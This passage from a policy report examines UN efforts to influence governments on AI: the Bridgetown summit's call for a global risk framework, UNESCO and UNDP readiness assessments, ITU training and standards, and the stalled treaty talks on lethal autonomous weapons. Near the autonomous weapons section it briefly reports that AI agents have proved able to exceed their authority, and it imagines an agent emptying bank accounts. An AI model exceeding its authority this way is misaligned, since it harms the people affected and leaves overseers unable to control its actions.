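Much of this is about capacity, despite the summit's title. That focus was probably necessary to win wide support, since governments had also put capacity-building first before the Geneva dialogue. It may still help with safety. A Caribbean testing centre could use shared chips to test how a model behaves in local creoles, in which AI systems perform worse and can be less safe. But the same chips could run a tourism chatbot, so a donor that wants to fund safety work would have to specify that in its grant terms.

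The Call to Action supports a fund with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. The Berliner Zeitung reported that the document names no donors and contains no firm financial commitments. Before the summit, UN officials had expected participants to make pledges.

### A framework within a year

At the summit, Guterres went further than he had in New York, where he had asked governments to begin discussions. He asked member states to develop "within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", Arab News reported. Governments could have met the earlier request by holding one meeting, but this one requires them to finish a text, and it will be clear by late November 2027 whether they have.

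Gill wants countries to keep their different national systems but with some common features. They would use the same terms, run comparable evaluations, and tell one another about serious incidents and near misses. They would also agree on which risks deserve priority and decide how to handle risks they cannot remove, for instance through insurance or better preparation.

If an AI agent emptied hundreds of accounts at a bank in Arvenia, the digital ministry might have nobody who could find out what happened. Gill, citing the World Development Report 2026, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Under a common framework, Arvenia could describe the attack in terms other governments use, learn whether the same model had caused trouble elsewhere and see earlier test results. This does not require a world regulator, but somebody has to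 collect the reports, and developers have to provide information they might prefer to keep private.

The proposal is vaguest about oversight. Gill told reporters that countries could use it to build up their own safety systems, and that it was neither a treaty nor regulation, according to Global Issues. An independent body could then review countries' methods and publish its findings, but it could not make a developer hand over a model unless a national law gave it that power. Voluntary guidance can still be useful, and Washington is familiar with the idea, since the US standards agency published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. But a voluntary framework depends on the companies that build the most capable systems choosing to take part.

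In his video message, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could enter markets, UN News reported. If a large economy wrote this requirement into law, it would reach the fifth degree of commitment. The UN could supply the common tests such a law would rely on, but only governments could close their markets to companies that refused.

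The twelve-month deadline looks too short. In 2025, governments needed eight months to settle the terms of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which they had already promised to create. They have made no such promise about a risk framework, and the General Assembly would first have to start a negotiation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have the job for almost eleven of the twelve months. Guterres said he would recommend that his successor pay special attention to control of AI, according to Mediafax, but the successor may have other priorities.

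Gill sees three chances in 2027 to turn the idea into action: the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, an AI summit in Switzerland in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The Manchester summit comes after Guterres's deadline. The other two could be used to prepare a text, but a full framework with an independent overseer would be unrealistic by November. A realistic result would be a short set of common definitions and a promise to exchange incident reports.

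### Who has endorsed it

The Berliner Zeitung reports that it remains unclear who will formally join the Bridgetown call, and it found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China. The hosts support the call, but attending the summit did not mean endorsing it, since no one negotiated or voted on the text. The guest list also does not show which absent countries refused to come and which could not send anyone at short notice.

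Signatures on two other texts do not show support for Bridgetown, although the signatories are the natural supporters of Guterres's framework. The Finnish and Norwegian call grew from 22 countries in September to 32 countries and the European Commission by 20 November. These additions came before the Bridgetown summit, so the summit itself cannot explain them. The other text is the Paris Call, which Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

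Governments showed little sign of further movement in the first days after the summit. The Emirati account of Al Kaabi's visit, published two days later, lists her country's achievements in AI but announces no new commitment. The Finnish transport ministry's main conclusion was that people should develop AI in a human-centred way and share its benefits more evenly, which few governments would dispute.

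### What Barbados did and what the officials did

Barbados reached a higher degree on the scale than any of its guests. It reached the fourth degree because, by co-hosting the summit, it gave at least staff and organisation to an international effort on AI safety. Mottley also made demands that UN officials could hardly have made on their own. Asked whether a frontier AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, she said yes. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency, and said the switch should be a condition of buying the model.

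A prime minister can make these demands of American companies and try to act on them at home, whereas a UN official who made them would soon face complaints from Washington. Barbados could put both conditions into its government contracts without waiting for a UN framework. But it has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could refuse and lose very little. The conditions would be stronger if Caribbean governments adopted them together, and UN officials could help draft common wording if asked.

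The officials seem to have supplied most of the substance. Guterres had proposed the risk framework to the Assembly two months earlier. Gill helped to organise the summit and worked out how it might lead to the meetings of 2027. The scientific panel held its second meeting alongside the summit and published a brief on capacity-building the day before, so ministers had new evidence on the part of the agenda that mattered most to many developing countries. The panel's experts, not the officials, decided the brief's conclusions.

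Guterres asked for a framework within a year, and Mottley gave that request the backing of a government and a summit where ministers discussed it. Without Barbados, he could still have made the request, but only in another speech. Mottley could have held a regional meeting on AI without the UN officials, but she would have found it harder to attract a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts and members of a panel that the whole UN had a say in appointing.

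The summit's visible effect on the other governments was that they spoke, which is the first degree. To reach the third degree, one of them would have to introduce or co-sponsor a resolution that starts talks on the framework. Barbados, Finland or Norway could do that, and any of them could ask Gill's staff for help with the wording.

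## Advising ministries: UN technical help with AI policy

Helping a ministry write a national AI policy brings UN staff together with the civil servants who will later advise on their country's position. This work attracts far less attention than a summit and can take most of a year, while UN officials can suggest wording for a resolution in an afternoon.

### From a strategy at home to a position abroad

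Suppose Arvenia, the invented country from earlier examples, asks a UN agency to help with its first AI strategy. The agency's adviser proposes a definition of a serious AI incident, and the digital ministry adopts it. She also notices that nobody in the government collects reports of these incidents, so the strategy assigns that job to the cybersecurity office. Two civil servants take a UN course on AI governance.

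A year later, a draft resolution on AI incidents reaches the ministry, and the same two civil servants advise on it. They recommend the definition they already use. They can also tell the foreign ministry that supporting the resolution would require almost no change, because Arvenia already follows its recommendations.

This influence may last longer than any gained by talking to a delegate, since the strategy stays in force after the delegate changes posts. But the foreign ministry can still overrule the two civil servants, or forget to consult them. UN advisers also work by invitation, so they mostly help governments that already wanted an AI policy.

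### UNESCO's Recommendation and its questionnaire

UNESCO's member states, then 193, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021. It is not binding, and it covers eleven policy areas, including impact assessment, data, gender, culture, education and health. Its political advantage is that so many governments contributed to it. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, it is the only significant international initiative on AI governance that developing countries broadly helped to develop.

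In the Recommendation, the members also asked UNESCO for a way to assess how ready each country was to carry it out. UNESCO responded with its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), a long questionnaire in five parts.

| Part | Examples of what a country's team has to find out |
|---|---|
| Legal | Whether the national AI strategy has a budget, and whether it requires impact assessments before certain uses of AI |
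| Social and cultural | How the country handles inclusion, public trust, the environment and health |
| Scientific and educational | How much the country spends on research, and how many AI specialists it has |
| Economic | How much companies spend on AI services, and whether they import them |
| Technical | How far away the nearest data centre is, and what share of the population has electricity |

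UNESCO's model plan for an assessment has seven steps, which each country can adapt:

1. UNESCO chooses a country after consulting its field offices, or the government asks for an assessment.
2. UNESCO staff seek support from senior politicians and set up a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups.
3. A local consultant coordinates the team and combines its findings.
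4. At a launch event, politicians show their support, UNESCO trains the team, and everyone agrees on a timetable.
5. Halfway through, the team discusses what is missing. It may have to ask senior officials for help with data that was hard to get.
6. The team presents a draft report to a wider group for comment.
7. UNESCO publishes the final report, with a roadmap that it prepares in consultation with the government.

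The plan suggests including the ministries for digital policy, education, science and research in the national team, but it doesn't mention the foreign ministry. Inviting one diplomat to the workshops would be an easy improvement if UNESCO wants its advice to affect what governments say abroad.

UNESCO also has its own Recommendation to promote. The first question is whether the government plans to implement it, for instance by setting up a national AI ethics commission.

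### How many countries have completed one

UNESCO had "worked with nearly 60 countries" on AI readiness by 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Índice Latam, a Latin American AI index, counts about 50, including 14 in Latin America. Both figures cover countries that have used the assessment method, whether or not they have finished, so the number of assessments completed by 2026 is uncertain.

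Chile, Cambodia and India are among the countries with a finished report. Cambodia had no final AI strategy, and responsibility was partly fragmented between institutions, according to OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). India presented its report at the AI summit it hosted in February 2026, after consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*. UNESCO wrote that report with the Indian government's AI programme. Such close collaboration makes a government more likely to use the findings, but also gives it a chance to soften them.

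### Chile, from assessment to bill

Chile was the first country to complete an assessment. UNESCO contracted a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, which worked with the science ministry and finished in under a year. Foresight Consulting (2024) describes three stages: a diagnosis of AI in Chile, a roadmap prepared with different groups, and recommendations for a national strategy. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supported the work.

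On 2 May 2024 the Chilean government launched an updated national AI policy and an AI bill. According to UNESCO (2024), the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said the update had incorporated the results of the assessment, which had been key to identifying gaps in governance. The head of UNESCO was at the event, which gave Etcheverry a reason to praise the assessment. But a minister publicly linked a UN assessment to a change in her country's policy, and that is better evidence of influence than any available for the Secretary-General's private conversations.

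UNESCO's influence on the bill is less clear. The bill sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to no evident risk, much like the European Union's AI Act. Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, writes that many countries are deciding whether to take inspiration from the EU, the United States or neither. According to CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*, the Chilean text also merges the government's proposal with one from members of Congress, and draws on a committee of experts and on both OECD and UNESCO standards. Chile would probably have written an AI bill without UNESCO, but its contents might have been different.

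The Chamber of Deputies has approved the bill and sent it to the Senate, but it was still before Congress in June 2026. President Gabriel Boric, whose government introduced it, has left office. So far Chile has changed its stated policy, which is the second degree on the scale. If the bill passes, Chile will reach the fifth.

Some evidence suggests that governments in the region also carry this work abroad. Latin American and Caribbean states adopted joint declarations on AI in Santiago in 2023 and in Montevideo in 2024. In Santo Domingo they then agreed on priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026). These governments also listen to advisers other than UNESCO. In June 2026 Chile joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, Tanner and colleagues report. Chile's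 following the United States on trade is compatible with its following UNESCO on ethics.

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the readiness assessments. Such a study could compare countries that completed an assessment with similar countries that did not, and check how many roadmap items governments had carried out two years later. UNESCO may be slow to use the results. In discussing a 2026 management review by the JIU, the UN system's inspection unit, several member states' delegations listed the use of evaluations among UNESCO's recurring weaknesses.

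### The development programme and the telecommunication union

The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which works on poverty and development in poorer countries, has its own version of the assessment. UNDP completed 26 of these assessments between 2024 and 2026 and had 10 more under way in July 2026, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). It chose the countries based on government demand and its own priorities, so they are not a representative sample.

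UNDP's staff found that AI often enters a government through purchases, suppliers' platforms and infrastructure decisions. They therefore want assessments to show where risks and dependence on suppliers are already emerging. For example, if Arvenia's health ministry had just signed a five-year contract for a diagnostic chatbot, it would need advice on that contract more than it would need a vision statement.

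In October 2025, ITU launched a training course for officials in Geneva called "AI governance in practice", with participants from 33 countries. It has since taken the course to Africa, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. The course covers ethics, cybersecurity and law, and participants work together on five-year roadmaps for governing AI. Officials who take such a course may later write their countries' instructions on AI, and they will already know their counterparts in other countries.

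The course is a small part of what ITU does. In its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), ITU reported to its Council that it had over 100 AI activities of its own, ranging from help with national strategies to a farming advice service in Lesotho and AI clubs in African schools. ITU's annual catalogue listed 729 AI projects across the UN system in 2025, up from 406 a year earlier. ITU has asked its members for more money to keep up.

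### The AI for Good Global Commission

On 2 July 2026 ITU sought a more senior audience. Its Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with its co-chairs, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair.

The commission has about 44 members, including heads of state or government from countries such as Estonia, Namibia, Nigeria and Singapore, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. In its *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*, ITU says the commission should go beyond dialogue and identify "practical pathways" to trust, responsible innovation and human capability.

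At their first meeting, on 8 July, the commission's members made it their priority to close the digital divide for the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That is a worthwhile goal, but it has little to do with preventing serious harm from AI. It also suits the member companies, since people who are offline cannot buy their products.

For an official who works on AI safety, the commission's main value is access. A president who sits on it can instruct every ministry at home, so a short conversation there might achieve more than months of work with a digital ministry. But AI companies have the same access there, and there is no public sign yet that the commission has changed any government's position.

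### How much of this help concerns AI safety

Most of this help concerns access, skills and ethics. No heading in UNESCO's questionnaire covers tests of advanced models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. UNESCO launched the method in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, when few ministries were asking about these topics.

ITU comes closer in its technical standards. One of its study groups is working on security threats from AI agents and on ways to verify an agent's identity. On 9 July 2026 ITU announced another group, which will develop frameworks to keep agents' behaviour trustworthy and accountable (ITU, 2026). Once finished, these standards could be useful to a ministry that is buying AI agents.

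Ethics and safety do overlap. An impact assessment of the kind UNESCO recommends might prevent serious harm, such as a welfare agency's AI system wrongly stopping payments to thousands of families. But a government could follow its whole UNESCO roadmap and still have no view on whether AI companies should share their test results. Its diplomats would arrive at talks on a risk framework with little to say about the most capable systems.

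The agencies have good reasons for this emphasis. Before the Geneva dialogue, governments put capacity-building first, and China also offers them cooperation, so an agency that offered only warnings would get few invitations. UNESCO could still add a few questions to its method without changing the method's character. It could ask who would respond if an AI agent attacked a bank, whether the government has a right to see a supplier's safety tests, and who can switch off a system.

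### What the 500 and the six teams are

The first of those questions leads back to the comparison Amandeep Singh Gill made shortly before the Bridgetown summit, between 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These are much more likely to be computer security incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks of all kinds, than the AI incident teams Mediafax described. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Gill raised the figure while discussing countries' capacity to deal with incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. He attributed it to the World Development Report, whose references include a World Bank guide to computer security incident response teams.

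The comparison probably makes the gap between national teams look wider than it is. There are fewer than 100 high-income countries, so many of the 500 teams must belong to companies, universities or individual agencies. The numbers also don't measure how well the teams work. But the gap is real, since only 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional team, according to World Bank experts cited in Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*. The World Bank classes around 25 countries as low-income, so this would mean about five teams.

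The World Bank (2025) calls such teams the digital equivalent of firefighters. It helped Ghana set up a national team and a cybersecurity authority, and people have used their contact point for reporting cybercrime more than 50,000 times. A team like this could isolate a bank's computers whether a person or an AI agent had broken into them. It could not judge whether the developer had tested the agent properly, so it covers only part of AI safety, though probably the part a poor country should build first.

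### Governments without frontier developers

One objection to this work is that UN advisers spend their time on the governments that matter least to AI safety. Chile, Cambodia and Ghana have no company that builds frontier AI, so even if all three adopted excellent AI laws, laboratories in California could go on training models as before. The scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

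The objection is right about how companies train models, but training is only one source of risk. Gill told Goldberg that risks arise wherever people deploy AI "without adequate safeguards, accountability, or understanding of local context". Governments without AI laboratories also have votes. In November 2026, 79 votes were enough to carry a draft on AI in a General Assembly committee. A few dozen well-advised governments could therefore help decide whether talks on a risk framework begin, although their votes would not bind the United States or China.

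Data centres give a smaller number of governments some leverage. A host country can make security checks or incident reports a condition of its permits. But only about a tenth of the computing power in those supercomputers lies outside the United States and China, so most of the countries that UN agencies advise have few large facilities to regulate.

Purchasing rules are more widely useful, because every government buys software. The World Bank calls public spending one of the most direct tools for influencing AI companies. In 2025 the US government told its agencies to require continuous impact assessments, human oversight and a right of appeal when they buy certain high-impact systems. Peru requires regular security audits in public bodies that use AI. UNESCO's questionnaire already covers procurement law, so UNESCO's advisers could suggest similar requirements when they assess a country.

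Rules also need people to enforce them. In a World Bank survey, 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries. Companies can also threaten to leave. After a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, the company said it might withdraw from the country of more than 200 million people. Small countries would do better to act together, as with the conditions Barbados wants, and an agency that advises dozens of ministries can help by suggesting the same contract clause to all of them.

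## Autonomous weapons: a test with a deadline

UN officials seldom say in advance what would count as success on AI, which makes their record hard to judge. António Guterres did so for autonomous weapons when he asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. He, the Red Cross and a coalition of more than 300 campaign groups pressed governments for three years to agree to one. Their campaign is the best available test of whether officials can influence states on AI, because its goal and deadline are public and governments voted on the subject every year.

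### What a treaty would cover

A lethal autonomous weapon chooses and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. A person switches it on, and it then uses its sensors and a stored description of what to hit. That person may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely isn't autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

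Reports differ on whether armies already use such weapons. Russia has reportedly killed people in Ukraine with fully autonomous drones, according to AFP's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, but IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence of fully autonomous killing yet. Outsiders often can't settle the question, because footage of a strike doesn't show whether a person approved it.

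Many supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and weapons that target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons, with limits on their use. Suppose Arvenia, the invented country from earlier examples, has a warship gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. Its navy could probably keep the gun, but might have to restrict where and for how long it operates. Arvenia could not buy a drone that searches a town for people who look like fighters.

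The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Armies must tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Russia considers these rules enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But states can disagree about what such general rules require of a machine, and a treaty would narrow that disagreement.

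### A veto for each of 128 states

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Separate agreements attached to the treaty, called protocols, deal with mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Campaigners like to cite the laser protocol because governments agreed on it before armies had begun to use the weapon widely.

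The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a result, as only five states can in the Security Council. The members hold a review conference about every five years. At the one in 2021, most governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for stopping them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference instead gave a group of governmental experts ten days in 2022 to discuss "possible measures".

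Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, has chaired this group of national delegates since 2024. The UN's disarmament office supports the chair, but its staff cannot overrule a delegation that refuses to agree.

### The officials' campaign

Guterres had been calling for a ban for years before he set a deadline. In July 2023, in the policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*, he asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate the others.

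On 5 October 2023 the Secretary-General repeated the date in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. They asked world leaders to open negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". Governments are used to hearing from the ICRC on what the laws of war require, so her signature made the appeal harder to dismiss as just another of his speeches.

Four weeks later, the General Assembly's First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). The resolution requested that Guterres collect governments' views and report back, which gave UN staff an official reason to write to every foreign ministry. Ministries that replied had to state a position in writing. His 2024 report repeated the 2026 deadline.

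The second resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. These were open to the more than 60 UN members that don't belong to the convention, and no single state could stop the discussion. Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow* reported that Guterres told the participants that machines able to kill without human control were "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), 96 states attended, about half the UN's membership, although the meeting had no power to make decisions. States did not order a second round, and their next resolution only encouraged "further exchanges" without saying where these should take place.

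Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in 2026, shortly before the deadline. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reported that on 13 November Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for binding rules, and that three days later Guterres urged the convention's review conference to "seize this moment".

### Four votes in the General Assembly

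The First Committee has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since the appeal.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | A finished draft from the expert group, "with a view to future negotiation" |
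| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument |

The 2023 resolution did not call for negotiations. Three years later, nearly as many states voted for a text that did, so governments had moved even though the vote totals had barely changed.

Small changes in the vote totals mean little, because delegations miss votes. The 2023 resolution received 152 votes in favor in the full Assembly, 12 fewer than in the committee. When the full Assembly confirmed the 2024 resolution, support rose to 166 as Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

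In 2023 Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia did. By 2026 Israel and the United States had joined those three in voting against. The United States had voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024.

China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine states that abstained in 2026. China says it favours a binding treaty once conditions are ripe, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, but it has not said what those conditions are.

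### Who persuaded whom

Guterres's campaign came late in a longer one for binding rules, which began in 2013. By December 2021, 68 states had called for a legal instrument at the UN, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, and 70 signed a joint statement on the subject in 2022. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) put the number of states in favour of a treaty at 130. These are a campaign's own counts, and they depend on what counts as support. In December 2021, Human Rights Watch counted only 40 states, compared with Stop Killer Robots' 68. The growth is still too large to be explained by differences in counting.

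Some of the officials' words did appear in the texts. The 2025 resolution notes Guterres's calls for negotiations and his distinction between weapons to prohibit and weapons to regulate. In September 2026 Austria's delegate cited the renewed appeal as a reason to finish quickly. But Austria's foreign minister had already called for new law in 2021, so Guterres had given an argument to a country that shared his view. The ICRC says that the 2023 vote "mirrored" the joint appeal, which does not mean that the appeal caused the vote, and the ICRC is not a neutral judge because it helped make the appeal.

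The evidence that governments persuaded one another is stronger. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the group's draft was good enough to start negotiations. When the group met in March 2026, a little over 40 states held that view. By the end of the week more than 70 did, after a group of African states joined the call, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. Outsiders can date that change to within five days and see which governments led it, but there is no comparable evidence that UN officials changed governments' positions. No government has publicly said that Guterres changed its mind.

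The officials probably did contribute the deadline. It gave Austria, Brazil and the campaigners a shared way to measure delay, and the convention's members had to explain every year why they were not on course. Without it, diplomats might have discussed "possible measures" for longer. On the five-step scale, most states reached the third step by voting for or sponsoring a resolution. That is easy for a country that has no such weapons, but France and Germany, which both have large arms industries, also called for a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules.

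### What the expert group agreed

The convention's members first responded to the joint appeal in November 2023, and their response was discouraging. They told the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group would meet for ten days a year and report to the review conference in 2026. This timetable alone made the deadline almost impossible to meet, because the experts would finish their draft only a few months before the treaty was due.

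The group adopted its report by consensus in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result" when he presented it. According to his summary, the agreed elements cover five subjects:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapons;
- the application of the laws of war to them;
- human judgement and control over their use;
- ways to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life, including a requirement that people can understand its likely effects;
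- responsibility and accountability.

The group asked the review conference to endorse these elements and to decide, again by consensus, how the work should continue. It did not recommend a treaty. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down".

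Both descriptions can be right. Russia and the United States belong to the convention, and neither blocked a text that says people must exercise judgement and control over these weapons. They could accept it because it was not binding and left open whether it would ever become so.

### What the review conference decided

Governments went to Geneva in November 2026 with three timetables to choose from. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to lead the autonomous weapons talks, suggested 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding text.

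On the first morning of the conference, Russia refused to adopt the agenda unless observers, including the European Union, spoke only at the end of the session. No other state supported Russia, but the consensus rule allowed a single state to block the agenda. Delegates spent the whole week in informal talks and never reviewed the convention's existing rules, which was the purpose of the conference.

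Early on 21 November, after talks through the night, the members agreed that the expert group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, quotes the same mandate and adds that Russia also had the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" removed. The group may recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). The members would then have to agree to that by consensus too.

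Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She was unlikely to call it a failure, because she has to work with all 128 parties for the next two years, but she has a point. The group's task was to discuss possible measures in 2021 and to write elements of an instrument in 2023, and now it is to write the instrument itself. A treaty is conceivable at that pace, though Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that states had merely agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

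### Was the deadline met?

UN officials have not moved member states to meet their deadline on autonomous weapons. At the end of 2026 there is no treaty, no agreement to negotiate one and no decision on whether the planned text will be binding. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations, but his appeal with Spoljaric asked governments to finish them by then, a harder target. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that Nakamitsu confirmed Guterres had wanted a treaty "negotiated and even concluded" this year.

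States that want a treaty could still bypass the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a new protocol. The Secretary-General must then ask all the others for their views, and if a majority (at least 65 parties) agrees, a negotiating conference follows. By August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft.

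That is one more than the article requires, but some of the 66 might not want to negotiate without the main military powers. The British delegate called the convention "uniquely suited" to this work in September, and Russia warned that moving to another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty without Russia, Israel or the United States could make such weapons less respectable and harder to sell, but it would not stop those three countries from building them.

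### What follows for civilian frontier AI

The failure doesn't show that a UN agreement on civilian AI is hopeless. Guterres was asking for a binding treaty, the highest degree on the scale, in a forum where every member has a veto, during wars in which drones were already deciding battles. The risk framework he requested in Bridgetown would be voluntary, and the General Assembly could adopt it by majority vote. Given what happened in the Geneva talks, its supporters should keep it out of any body that decides by consensus.

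In other respects, the campaign against autonomous weapons had advantages that efforts to govern civilian AI lack: an existing treaty to build on, meetings since 2014, an established body of law and the ICRC as a partner. Governments still took until 2026 to agree on a description of the weapons. They have barely begun to discuss what counts as a serious AI incident or which tests a frontier model should pass, so Guterres's twelve-month timetable for a framework looks even less realistic than his deadline for the weapons treaty.

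Russia did most of the blocking in Geneva, but it matters much less for frontier AI because the leading laboratories are elsewhere. The American vote is the more worrying precedent. Between 2024 and 2026, Guterres repeated his appeal with the ICRC's support and more governments backed a treaty, yet the United States changed presidents and went from voting yes to voting no. If one election can outweigh three years of appeals, officials cannot expect resolutions and speeches to keep a major AI power from changing its position.

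Frontier AI may be easier for governments to regulate than autonomous weapons because private companies build it. Requiring safety tests restrains those companies, whereas limiting autonomous weapons restrains a government's own army. Some AI companies have asked for such tests, while no army has campaigned for a treaty against its own drones. The companies may still withdraw their support once the rules are worked out in detail.

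Keeping weapons and civilian AI apart has a drawback, because the same model can work in a bank and in a targeting system. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC says that rules on weapons have become urgent partly because AI agents have proved able to exceed their authority, Excélsior reported. The UN's scientific panel has published evidence that they can, but its mandate forbids it to study weapons. Diplomats in the expert group can read the panel's findings on civilian systems, and Nakamitsu's staff could present them when the group resumes its work in 2027.

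## Earlier cases in which UN officials moved governments

UN officials have urged governments to act on many causes besides the autonomous weapons treaty. In the 1980s they helped bring about a treaty that almost ended production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 2020 António Guterres asked everyone fighting a war to stop, but most kept fighting. Enough time has passed in these cases to see what governments did after the speeches and votes, but it is too early to tell for most of the UN's work on AI.

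### What researchers have learned about UN staff

John Bolton, who later became the American ambassador to the UN, said in 1994 that the UN's headquarters could lose ten storeys and it wouldn't make any difference. According to Biermann's *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene*, many academics also paid UN staff little attention, because they thought of world politics as something states do. Researchers who have since studied the staff mostly disagree with Bolton.

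In *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore wrote histories of the International Monetary Fund, the UN refugee agency, and the UN Secretariat during the Rwandan genocide of 1994. They found that such organisations develop in ways their founders did not intend. Their earlier article, *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), explained where the staff's power comes from. Staff know more about their subject than most diplomats do, and people trust them because they seem to apply the rules neutrally. Staff also define categories. When the refugee agency's staff define a refugee, they affect who gets protection. If UN officials write the standard definition of a serious AI incident, they will similarly affect which events governments report to one another.

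Influence of this kind can also do harm. The Secretariat's staff had a strong habit of impartiality, so they treated the killing in Rwanda as a civil war between two sides and did not recommend an intervention in the first weeks. A reviewer of *Rules for the World* admired these histories but noted that they do not test a hypothesis. Barnett and Finnemore also noted that researchers in this field find it hard to tell what the staff want for themselves, because states create these organisations and write their missions.

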